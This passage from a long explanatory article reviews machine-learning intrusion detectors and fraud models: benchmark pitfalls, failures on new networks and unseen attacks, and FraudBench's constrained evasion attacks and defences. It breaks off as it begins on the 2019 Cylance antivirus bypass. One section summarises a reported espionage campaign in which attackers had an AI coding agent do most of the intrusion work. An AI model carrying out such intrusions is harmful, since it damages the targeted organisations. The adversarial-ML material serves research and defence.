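Removing those columns doesn't solve the problem. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest distinguished the appendices of different attacks by features such as header length and initial window size (how much data a computer is ready to receive at first). These features reflected quirks of the attack tools, not malicious behaviour. The model also recognised botnet traffic by its RST packets, so it had learned to detect refused connections. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became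 an important sign of botnet traffic, which makes even the new score of 0.99 a little suspect. For a slow denial-of-service attack, though, the model began to use the gaps between packets, as a human analyst would.

### Why Sommer and Paxson expected this

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examined why machine learning had done well in areas such as product recommendation but was rare in working intrusion detectors. They argued that learning algorithms are better at finding things that resemble their training examples than things that don't, but a detector meant to catch new attacks has to find things that don't. Such a detector usually learns what normal traffic looks like and treats everything else as suspicious, which assumes that its training examples cover all normal traffic.

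That assumption is hard to meet on real networks because traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and from site to site, so harmless anomalies are common. Errors also matter more than in an application like book recommendation, where a wrong suggestion does little harm. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do far more damage. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an unusual flow and a security problem. A detector may correctly report that a server sent ten times its normal traffic last night, but the analyst still has to find out whether someone stole data or the backup schedule changed.

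The last difficulty they described was evaluation, because real traffic is private and hard to label, and staged traffic may not resemble it. They advised researchers using machine learning here to pick a narrow task, learn what the detector is responding to, and examine its mistakes. The work on CIC-IDS2017 supports this advice, because Engelen and colleagues found the shortcuts by asking which features the model used.

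### Ten common mistakes

Arp and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, turned such concerns into a list of ten pitfalls.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the labels are wrong |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
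| Spurious correlations | The model learns an artefact instead of the attack |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the model or its threshold on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with a simpler method |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides important errors |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
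| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the model itself |

"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over the previous decade and found at least three common machine learning pitfalls in every one. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. These were strong papers, so the problem isn't confined to careless work. In one case study, a simple check on the number of packets spotted a botnet at least as well as an ensemble of neural networks, which shows why it matters to compare a detector with a simple baseline.

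Some pitfalls are hard to avoid even for authors who know about them. In *GreenNIDS*, Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula (2026) cite the list but acknowledge that they chose the values for filling gaps in their data before separating training rows from test rows. This could let information from the test set reach the model, though the effect may be small. The GeNIS dataset, which Silva and colleagues used, was designed to avoid earlier flaws, but 92.63% of its flows are malicious, so the base-rate problem applies to scores on it too.

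Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes one comparison in which random forests reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks 98%, and others in which different kinds of neural network came first. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in test design, which can shift the scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

### The same records in a different order

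*Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (Youssef, 2026) shows how easily a test can change a ranking. A streaming detector processes records one after another, so researchers have to arrange a dataset into a sequence. Youssef arranged 1.6 million records from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 in two ways. One sequence was chronological. The other cycled through the days from Monday to Friday, taking one record from each day in turn. In both, Youssef used the first 70% of records for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing.

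When the records were sorted by time, the test set came entirely from the end of Friday, and 68.2% of its records were attacks. When the records were in mixed order, the test set also included harmless records from the other days, which reduced the share of Friday's attacks to 25.2%. The two test sets shared only 78,000 of their 240,000 records.

With the data in time order, a statistical outlier detector called ECOD had a PR-AUC of 0.755, against 0.728 for a detector that looks for sudden changes in the stream. In the mixed order, the change detector did better, with 0.545 against 0.419 for ECOD. The comparison somewhat favours ECOD, because it trained only on rows known to be benign, while the change detector used no labels.

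When Youssef scored both detectors only on the 78,000 shared records, the change detector led in both arrangements. The reversal therefore seems to come from which records end up in the test set, and hardly from the order in which the detectors saw earlier traffic. The winner also depended on where the test set began. With the records in chronological order, ECOD led at three of seven possible starting points, so a paper's result from a single starting point may be due to chance.

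Youssef found a similar problem when pooling three recordings from another dataset, LITNET-2020. Attacks made up 6.5% of the pooled test set, but 0.2%, 3.5% and 15.8% of the individual recordings' test sets. The change detector scored 0.943 on the pool and 0.394 on the recording with the most attacks, so the pooled score would be a poor guide to performance on that kind of traffic.

### From one network to another

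A model that has learned the peculiarities of one network should fail on another, and several studies have tested this. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) used UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and TON_IoT, which contains traffic from connected devices. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on both.

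| Model | UNSW-NB15 to itself | TON_IoT to itself | UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 99.8% | 38.1% | 39.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89.5% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 38.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.5% | 77.3% | 25.9% | 36.6% |

The table's 77.8% accuracy for logistic regression is about what a program would get by labelling every flow in TON_IoT an attack, since about 78% of those flows are attacks. The model's recall of 99.8% and precision of 77.9% together imply that it flagged almost every flow.

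The random forest did worse than guessing. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 38% of the attacks and 62% of the harmless flows in TON_IoT. When it was trained on TON_IoT and tested on the other dataset, it flagged 53% of attacks and 84% of harmless flows. Some of the patterns it had learned to treat as signs of an attack were apparently more common in harmless traffic on the new network.

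Some of the drop comes from the models having less information in the cross-network tests than in the tests on their own data, because the two datasets share only seven features. Hossain and colleagues didn't report how the seven-feature models performed on the network they were trained on, so the effect of having fewer features can't be separated from the effect of changing networks. Still, having fewer features is unlikely by itself to make a model worse than chance.

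Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained small models on traffic from an industrial test network and tested them on two others. To stop the models from memorising port numbers, a likely cause of failure on other networks, they replaced each port before training with one of four broad categories, such as "below 1024".

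The two best models still relied mainly on ports, but their shortcut was now the port's category instead of its number. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attacks as in the attacks on one target network, and 435 times as common as in those on the other. The models had few alternatives, however, because their only other features were the protocol and four TCP flags, and one target dataset didn't record the flags.

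Hakim and colleagues also found that the share of attacks in the test could change which target network looked harder. Training further on a small labelled sample from the new network helped some models much more than others. An operator would need such a sample to adapt a purchased detector, but it is likely to lack labelled attacks from its own network.

### Attacks that the model has never seen

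Moving to another network changes the harmless traffic, the devices and the attacks all at once. Zaro's experiment kept the network the same and changed only whether the model had seen a type of attack. For each of six attack families in the corrected CIC-IDS2017, Zaro removed that family from the training data and trained a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks on the rest. Zaro then measured how much of the missing family each model caught, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless flows, and repeated the experiment with five random samples.

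Zaro also tested the models on known attacks slightly altered to evade detection. The alterations changed only features that an attacker can influence, such as the size and timing of the packets it sends, and at most roughly doubled a typical feature's value. The last row of the table gives each model's result against the most successful of these evasion attacks.

| Share of attack flows caught | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
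|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Unseen distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen port scans | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Mean over all six unseen families | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Known attacks, altered to evade detection | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

All four models caught at least 99.9% of known attacks when nothing was altered. They also caught the unseen distributed attacks, probably because these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks left in the training data. For other attack families, the result could depend on chance. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs and about a quarter in the other three.

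Models that learn only from harmless traffic, the kind Sommer and Paxson described, did even worse on average. An Isolation Forest caught 10.5% of the attack flows, and an autoencoder, a neural network that flags whatever it cannot reproduce well, caught 4.6%. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and most attacks weren't odd enough to stand out from the strangest 1% of it.

AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so it can hide poor detection at the threshold actually used. On unseen port scans, XGBoost had a seemingly excellent AUC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of them at the chosen threshold. Even a 1% false-positive rate is lenient, given how rare attacks are in real traffic.

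The tree models did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The random forest caught 83% of unseen attacks on average and XGBoost 71%, but the convolutional network caught only 28.5%. How well a detector catches new attacks therefore depends a good deal on the model and the dataset, so neither 76% nor 23% can be treated as a general figure.

### Does training against evasion help with new attacks?

Some researchers train or test detectors on altered copies of known attacks, hoping the copies can stand in for attacks nobody has seen. Zaro originally planned to do this too, and added the held-out families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, as the transformer caught 94.6% of altered attacks but 23% of unseen ones.

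Resistance to evasion was also a poor guide to which model would detect unseen attacks best. The random forest and XGBoost were equally resistant, but the random forest caught almost twice as many. With only four models, the correlation between resistance to evasion and detection of unseen attacks was too uncertain to rely on. Hakim and colleagues likewise found no relation between a model's resistance to evasion and its performance on other networks.

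This is probably because an altered attack stays close to the original, while a new family may look entirely different. Training on altered copies helps a model detect flows slightly further from each known attack, but the model would still miss a password-guessing flow that is far from all of them.

This is strong evidence that resistance to evasion doesn't prove a detector can catch new attacks. It is weaker evidence about training against evasion, because Zaro didn't train any of the models that way. Such training could conceivably push a model towards features that also help it catch new attacks. Until someone tests this, a supplier who claims this benefit should have to show results on attack families that were absent from training.

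### An intrusion run largely by AI

Attacks by AI agents offer a way to test intrusion detectors that no benchmark designer has staged. In November 2025, Anthropic described one such campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It believed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

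Anthropic reports that it noticed suspicious activity on its own service in mid-September 2025, investigated, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. A model's supplier can see the instructions an attacker gives the model, but a flow-based detector at the target has only flow records. Anthropic's success is therefore little evidence of whether such a detector would have caught the intrusion.

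The attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, so some of their traffic may have looked like the scans and password guessing in existing training data. That similarity might have helped a detector that had learned to recognize the attacks themselves, but probably not one that had learned features specific to a test network.

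## FraudBench: testing fraud models against altered records

Zeng and colleagues published the FraudBench benchmark in August 2026 to measure how easily small changes to a record mislead a fraud or credit model. A thief whose €240 order fails can try again with a cheaper item or from another phone. FraudBench imitates this by altering rows of public datasets, then counts how many of the model's decisions change. On one dataset, the count averaged 3.7 or 2,832.3 over three runs, depending on how the researchers handled altered rows that could not exist in reality.

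### Why "small" means little in a financial record

Researchers first studied evasion attacks mainly on images. They added faint noise to a photograph and looked for noise that made a model mistake, say, a cat for a dog. In symbols, the attacker has an input *x* and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model wrong about *x* + *δ*, subject to

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel, and *ε* is a limit the researcher chooses. If *ε* is small, a person still sees a cat, so the model's new answer must be a mistake.

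This works much less well for payments. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether anyone would notice a payment changing from $200 to $201, or a device changing from an Android phone to an iPhone. There is no sensible answer, because nobody compares the payment with an original. A large change can also suit the thief, who gains more if the payment that gets past the detector is $2,000 instead of $200.

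A numerically small change can also alter the facts. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field is different, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a model is right to change its decision.

### Valid records and mutable features

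Many altered rows are simply impossible. A feasibility constraint is a rule that every valid record must satisfy, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, add such rules to the definition of an attack. They write the permitted changes to a record as

*Δ*(*x*) = { *δ* : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *x* + *δ* satisfies *Ω* }

where *Ω* is the list of rules. Some rules set a range, such as a positive amount. Others set a type, so that a number of accounts is a whole number and a card has exactly one brand. The hardest ones relate several features to each other. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, for example. In the 2023 version of this work, Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies it. For the account rule the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with 12 open accounts out of 10 has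 a penalty of 2, and the attack software can try to reduce it.

A mutable feature is one that the attacker can change. The list *m* has a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for every other feature, and the attacker must keep *δᵢ* = 0 wherever *mᵢ* = 0. Simonetto and colleagues treat this requirement as one more constraint, but Zeng and colleagues keep it separate, which is useful because a record can be valid even if the attacker could not produce it. For example, a credit history with two fewer missed payments is valid, but the applicant cannot edit the credit bureau's files.

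Some features fall in between, because the bank calculates them after the customer has submitted the payment. A thief cannot write to the field that compares the amount with the customer's average, but he changes it whenever he changes the amount. (Attackers who alter files or network traffic have a similar difficulty, since the program must still run and the traffic must still follow its protocol.)

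### Four versions of one attack

Zeng and colleagues mainly attacked a small neural network with two hidden layers, using CAPGD, the gradient attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. Software can compute a neural network's gradient, which shows which way to change each feature to increase the model's error. The attack changes the record slightly in that direction, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. FraudBench does this ten times.

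FraudBench rescales the features and sets *ε* to 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for each numerical feature. In the Lending Club loans studied in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), that would be about $836 in loan amount, $6,160 in annual income or 0.45 percentage points in interest rate.

Zeng and colleagues ran the attack in four ways, with the same trained model and the same limit each time:

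- **Unconstrained.** The attack changes any feature, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtering.** The researchers take the same altered records and afterwards throw out those that break a rule.
- **Repair.** After each of the ten steps, the software corrects the record so that it satisfies certain rules again.
- **Repair and mask.** The software also blocks changes to features that the attacker cannot control.

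One equation covers the last version, and the others leave parts of it out:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Π*( Proj( *x*ₜ + *m* ⊙ *Δ*ₜ ) )

The attack computes a change *Δ*ₜ to the current record *x*ₜ. Multiplying this change feature by feature (⊙) with the mask *m* cancels changes to features that the attacker cannot control. Proj pulls back any feature that has moved further than *ε* from its original value, and *Π* repairs the result. If the attack doesn't use masking, every entry of *m* is 1, and if it doesn't use repair, *Π* leaves the record unchanged.

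The model stores a category, such as a card's brand, as a set of columns, with a 1 for the right brand and a 0 for the others. An attack can turn this into 0.92 Visa and 0.08 Mastercard, which no real card could have, so the repair sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. But the attack can change each value by at most 0.1, so the original brand stays at 0.9 or above, and the others at 0.1 or below. If the code follows the published description, the repair always restores the original brand and the attack can change only numeric fields, whereas a real thief can also use a different card.

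Zeng and colleagues call their unconstrained attack "unmodified CAPGD", which is slightly odd because the published version of CAPGD already penalises broken rules and repairs the record at every step. Presumably they ran it without giving it any rules.

### A loan that no longer adds up

The clearest rule in FraudBench concerns loan instalments. For a loan of *P* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *t* months, the fixed monthly payment is

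instalment = *P* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If lowering the amount to 9,500 would make the model approve the loan, and the attack changes nothing else, the record still contains 332.14 when the correct instalment is 315.54. A lender that checks its data would reject the record before the model scored it.

Filtering discards this record and counts the attack as a failure. Repair writes 315.54 into the instalment field and continues the attack from there. An applicant would not need to know the formula, because he would ask for 9,500 and the lender's system would calculate the instalment.

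Almost no records survive filtering because an unconstrained attack changes the amount, the rate and the instalment separately, so the three rarely still agree at the end. A low number of surviving records is therefore a sign of a clumsy attack and gives little evidence about the model.

### Results for the neural network

The table gives the PR-AUC and the average number of valid flips, which are altered records that satisfy the rules and change the model's prediction. The Lending Club dataset covers personal loans, IEEE-CIS covers online payments, and Sparkov covers simulated card payments.

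| Test | Lending Club PR-AUC | Valid flips | IEEE-CIS PR-AUC | Valid flips | Sparkov PR-AUC | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| Filtering | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| Repair | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Repair and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

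A team that tested its loan model with filtering would conclude that the model was nearly immune, because its PR-AUC only drops from 0.308 without an attack to 0.306 with one. With repair and the mask, an attack under the same limit on changes produces about 765 times as many valid flips and ruins the model's ranking.

The filtered PR-AUC is even less informative than it seems. Zeng and colleagues write that they discard invalid records and score the rest. But on IEEE-CIS none of the altered records was valid, which should have left nothing to score. The model still got 0.433, exactly its result without an attack. This would make sense if the researchers replaced each invalid record with the original. In that case, the filtered score is little more than the ordinary test score.

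The fourth dataset is the public card data, with a fraud rate of 0.17%. Its features are anonymized, so there are no rules for altered records to break, and filtering made no difference. The attack reduced PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598, but results varied far more than that between runs. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in this dataset's test set.

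### Why the two datasets diverge

The mask raised the number of valid flips on Lending Club and almost eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features that matter to the model overlap with those the attacker can change. A lender's model relies on features the applicant fills in, such as loan amount and income, while a payment model relies heavily on internal risk features that the payment company calculates. With those internal features frozen, PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS was 0.412 under attack and 0.433 without an attack, a gap smaller than the variation between runs (0.033).

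On Lending Club, the mask increased the number of valid flips, but it doesn't seem to have made the attack better at fooling the model. With repair alone, the attack produced about 2,829 flips, of which 73.2% were valid. With the mask, it produced 2,832, all of them valid. The repair enforces only the instalment formula, so the attack could still break other rules, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. The mask stops the attack from changing credit-bureau fields like these, so they stay consistent.

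The low figure for IEEE-CIS depends on the mask Zeng and colleagues chose, which they call conservative. Many of the dataset's columns have no public explanation, so outsiders have to guess which ones a thief could influence. A mask for single records also leaves out what a thief can do over several payments. He can't directly edit the count of a card's recent payments, but he can change it by waiting a day or making a few small purchases first.

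Niewzwaag and colleagues used a different mask for Lending Club and got a much milder result. Their attack could change income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit, loan purpose and postcode, but not the loan's amount, rate or term. The neural network's AUC (not PR-AUC) fell from 0.903 to about 0.872. The studies also differ in other ways, including the model and feature scaling, so the mask may not fully explain the milder result. Still, to assess its exposure, a lender should first establish which fields an applicant can falsify and which of those it verifies.

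### What counts as a successful attack

FraudBench records a flip whenever the prediction for the altered record differs from the prediction for the original. A flip can therefore be a bad borrower who now gets a loan or a good borrower whose altered application looks like a default. No applicant would want the second kind, but the published tables don't separate the two. If Zeng and colleagues attacked the whole test set of about 26,800 loans, the 2,832 flips are about 11% of it. That figure includes both kinds of flip, so it isn't the share of bad borrowers who could get a loan.

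The effect on PR-AUC may be larger. About 20% of the loans end in default, so random ranking would score about 0.20. The attacked model scored 0.105, which is close to the lowest possible score at that default rate and means that it ranked nearly every defaulter below nearly every reliable borrower. Such a reversal is much easier if the attack also makes good applications look worse, but a fraudster cannot rewrite other people's applications. The model was also easy to disrupt because it scored only 0.308 before the attack.

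*Constrained Adaptive Attack* avoids the problem by attacking only records that the model had classified correctly and that belong to the class an attacker wants to hide, such as botnet traffic or loans that the lender should reject. Every success is then one that an attacker would want. FraudBench could report its results in the same way without a new experiment.

Altering a loan application can also change the applicant's actual risk. Someone who asks for 9,500 instead of 10,000 will owe less and may be a slightly better risk. FraudBench keeps the original loan's label, so it counts the model's changed decision as an error when it could be correct. Lying about income doesn't change the applicant's real income, so a test that allowed only false statements would be closer to fraud.

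This also affects how far the headline result applies to payment fraud. Lending Club is a dataset of loan defaults, which Zeng and colleagues included because its rules are richer than those in the fraud datasets. Most people who default did not intend to deceive anyone. On the two payment datasets that have rules, repair and the mask together left 4.3 and 13.0 valid flips, in test sets containing very roughly 410 and 160 frauds respectively. On Sparkov, PR-AUC still fell by a fifth, which is a real but limited weakness.

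The other limits mostly concern precision. Three runs are few when frauds are so rare. Zeng and colleagues split the data at random rather than by date, so the model trains and tests on payments from the same period and the results don't account for drift. An attacker who adapts while the honest data also changes may do better than in FraudBench.

### Attacks on XGBoost

Boosted trees have no useful gradient for CAPGD to follow. For example, a tree's output might stay constant as the amount rises from €150 to €199, then jump at €200. Zeng and colleagues therefore used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. This attack requires the model's scores but not access to its internal workings.

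| Dataset | Neural network, attacked | Neural network, filtered | XGBoost, attacked | XGBoost, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.305 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.625 | 0.109 | 0.678 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack and the highest after filtering. Zeng and colleagues also tested an ensemble that averages logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The ensemble ranked neither first nor last on IEEE-CIS, but on Lending Club it replaced XGBoost as the top model after filtering. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of test can change which model a bank would select.

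The comparison is correct but less informative than it looks. The neural network's filtered scores are again almost identical to its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking is close to an ordinary ranking of accuracy. The unconstrained ranking mostly reflects impossible records, because only 3% of the altered IEEE-CIS records for XGBoost were valid. Zeng and colleagues never ran Square Attack with repair or the mask. FraudBench therefore doesn't measure what a realistic attacker could do to the kind of model that banks use most often.

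A partial check with another attack, HopSkipJump, gives further reason for caution. On the public card data, Square Attack flipped fewer than one prediction per run and left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774. HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final decisions, reduced the PR-AUC to 0.002. HopSkipJump in its usual form has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it may have altered the records far more than Square Attack did. Still, a model's resistance to one attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

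Simonetto and colleagues describe ten levels of attacker knowledge, from full access to the model and its training data to no access to either and no knowledge of the rules. FraudBench's gradient attack assumes full access, which few fraudsters have. Square Attack is more realistic, but it uses the model's score, and a thief who sees only "approved" or "declined" has less information than that. Each failed attempt may also get the card blocked.

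### What TabularBench adds

TabularBench, an earlier benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, covers more than 200 neural models on five datasets, including Lending Club loans, phishing addresses and botnet traffic. Among models with ordinary training, those that resisted unconstrained attacks were no more likely to resist attacks that respect the rules. FraudBench adds to this work mainly by keeping the model fixed while varying only the test, and by looking at payments.

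TabularBench uses a stronger attack, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines CAPGD with a slower search called MOEVA. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, recombines and mutates them, and favours those that fool the model, differ little from the originals and break few rules. The combination is up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

The botnet dataset, which has 360 constraints, shows why the search is necessary. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural designs that detected 95% to 98% of the malicious traffic, and CAPGD didn't reduce the detection rate of any of them. In TabularBench, which includes the search, two of the same five designs were unaffected, but the detection rates of the others fell to 94.1%, 40.8% and zero.

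### What a change costs the attacker

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of 0.1 standard deviations has no monetary meaning. Under this limit, $6,160 of extra income, which an applicant can type into a form, counts the same as 0.45 points off the interest rate, which the lender sets. Niewzwaag and colleagues also used a limit of 0.1, but as a fraction of each feature's full range. The highest income in their raw data is $8.7 million, so unless they removed such outliers, their attack could have added hundreds of thousands of dollars to an applicant's income.

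Kireev and colleagues propose to measure attacks in money instead. If *g* is what the attacker gains from a successful record *x*′ and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *x*′, the attack is worthwhile when

*g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the smallest profit that the attacker will accept. Suppose a thief can pay $30 to make a payment appear to come from the customer's own phone. He would do so for a $200 purchase but not for a $20 one, although the altered features are the same. A bank cannot know these prices exactly, but it only needs a lower bound. A model that holds out against attackers with cheap methods also holds out against those who pay more.

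FraudBench also found that a defence that treats every record as equally important can make a model weaker against attackers who target the most valuable ones.

Someone has to estimate these costs for every feature. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a cost that software can calculate for any table. This cost combines the largest change to any feature, as a share of that feature's range, with the number of features changed. CaFA also finds the rules automatically, by searching the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur. After attacking the model, it uses a logic solver to move the altered record to the nearest one it can find that satisfies the rules.

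Automatic rules save work but make mistakes. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the best set of 5,000 rules caught 75% of deliberately corrupted records and wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine ones. An earlier method with 51,000 rules caught only 8% of the corrupted records. Calling a flip "valid" therefore means only that the altered record passes the rules in use. FraudBench's rules for IEEE-CIS mostly require categories to be whole and amounts not to be negative, so they probably let through many payments that a bank's own checks would stop.

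Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages. They edited each page by hand to match the altered record, and about 55% of the pages then evaded the detector. A version of CaFA that ignored the 5,000 rules and only changed as few features as possible did just as well on these pages, probably because fewer changes are less likely to make a record inconsistent. None of CaFA's datasets concerns payment fraud, and all its target models are neural networks.

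*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives unrealistic records less weight instead of excluding them. An altered record gets full weight up to a certain distance from the original and a tenth of that weight at twice the distance. Invalid categories can add to the distance. The researchers demonstrate AURORA on a boosted-tree intrusion detector, a type of model that gradient attacks can't test. But AURORA checks only the form of each feature, so a loan record with the wrong instalment would pass.

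### Clipping and adversarial training

Zeng and colleagues tested two defences for the neural network. The simpler one, input clipping, pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model scores the record. For the other, adversarial training, the researchers attack the model during training and add the altered records, correctly labelled, to the training data. The table gives PR-AUC under repair and mask, or under the unconstrained attack for the public card data.

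| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, clipping | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |
| Public card data | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.580 |

Clipping never helped, because almost no altered value comes near the limit. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, the average loan is about $14,100, so clipping would begin near $39,200, while the attack changes a loan by at most $836. Clipping does change genuine extreme values, and unusually large amounts are often a sign of fraud. This is probably why clipping made the two payment models worse.

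Adversarial training worked much better on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club it removed the attack's entire effect. Averaging several models was not an adequate substitute. The ensemble scored 0.108 on Lending Club and only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS. It is unclear how Zeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack on an ensemble that contains XGBoost, so these two figures deserve less trust than the rest.

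The researchers measured the gains from adversarial training only against the attack used in training, with the same limit. To see what happens when the attacks differ, Niewzwaag and colleagues trained models on one kind of altered record at a time and tested them on several. Protection carried over well from one gradient attack to another, but only weakly to a cruder attack that sets features to their highest or lowest values. Mixing several attacks in training gave the most balanced results. These findings bear on the question that Zaro's intrusion experiments left open, and suggest that training against evasion gives little protection against attacks that look very different from those used in training.

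In FraudBench, a neural network trained on gradient attacks had an AUC of 0.952 to 0.959 on attacked loans, well above its 0.903 on ordinary loans without such training. This result is suspiciously good, because an attack should not make bad borrowers easier to spot. A likely explanation is that pushing their records towards "fully paid" leaves a recognisable pattern, and the model learned to treat that pattern as a sign of default. A fraudster who falsified his application in some other way would not leave this pattern.

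Adversarial training can also fail outright. The next table shows TabularBench's accuracy results for five neural network designs on Lending Club loans that the lender should reject.

| Design | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
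| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the five designs scored within about three percentage points of each other when not under attack, so an ordinary test does not show which ones are fragile. Adversarial training restored almost all of the performance that TabTransformer and RLN lost under attack. It did little for VIME, and it made STG and TabNet miss most or all of the bad loans even without an attack. A bank that tried this defence on only one design could conclude either that it works or that it fails, depending on the design.

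### Trees that allow for evasion

Adversarial training of this kind relies on gradients, so it doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees, which can still be fooled by small changes to a record. Suppose most frauds in the training data are payments of around €205. An ordinary tree would learn to split on whether the amount is over €200, and a thief could get past it by spending €6 less. Splitting on whether the device is new might separate the training data slightly less well, but that feature is harder to fake.

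*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) builds this reasoning into the training of the tree. The algorithm starts from a description of what the attacker can change. It chooses each split to leave the fewest errors after the attacker has moved records to the other side wherever he can and it helps him. A further condition prevents later splits from giving the attacker openings that earlier ones had closed. On three public datasets, the resulting ensembles were accurate and almost unaffected by evasion within the described limits. An attacker who can change more than the designers assumed may still get through.

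*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) assigns each feature an attack cost, which can differ for increases and decreases. For example, making an account look older takes months of waiting, while a thief can lower a payment amount at once but then steals less. The method concentrates protection on the changes that are easy for an attacker and leaves the model free to use features that are hard to fake.

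The same paper measures robustness by finding the smallest set of changes that evades the whole ensemble. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method that needs no gradient. FraudBench would benefit from an attack like this, with the bank's own rules and mask added, because it would test XGBoost as rigorously as the neural network was tested.

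## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus model

FraudBench alters rows in a table, and nobody has to make the payments those rows describe. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small security company in Sydney, altered real malicious files and got CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, to accept most of them. BlackBerry had bought Cylance, the company that made it, that year for $1.4 billion.

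### Why a game could outweigh malware

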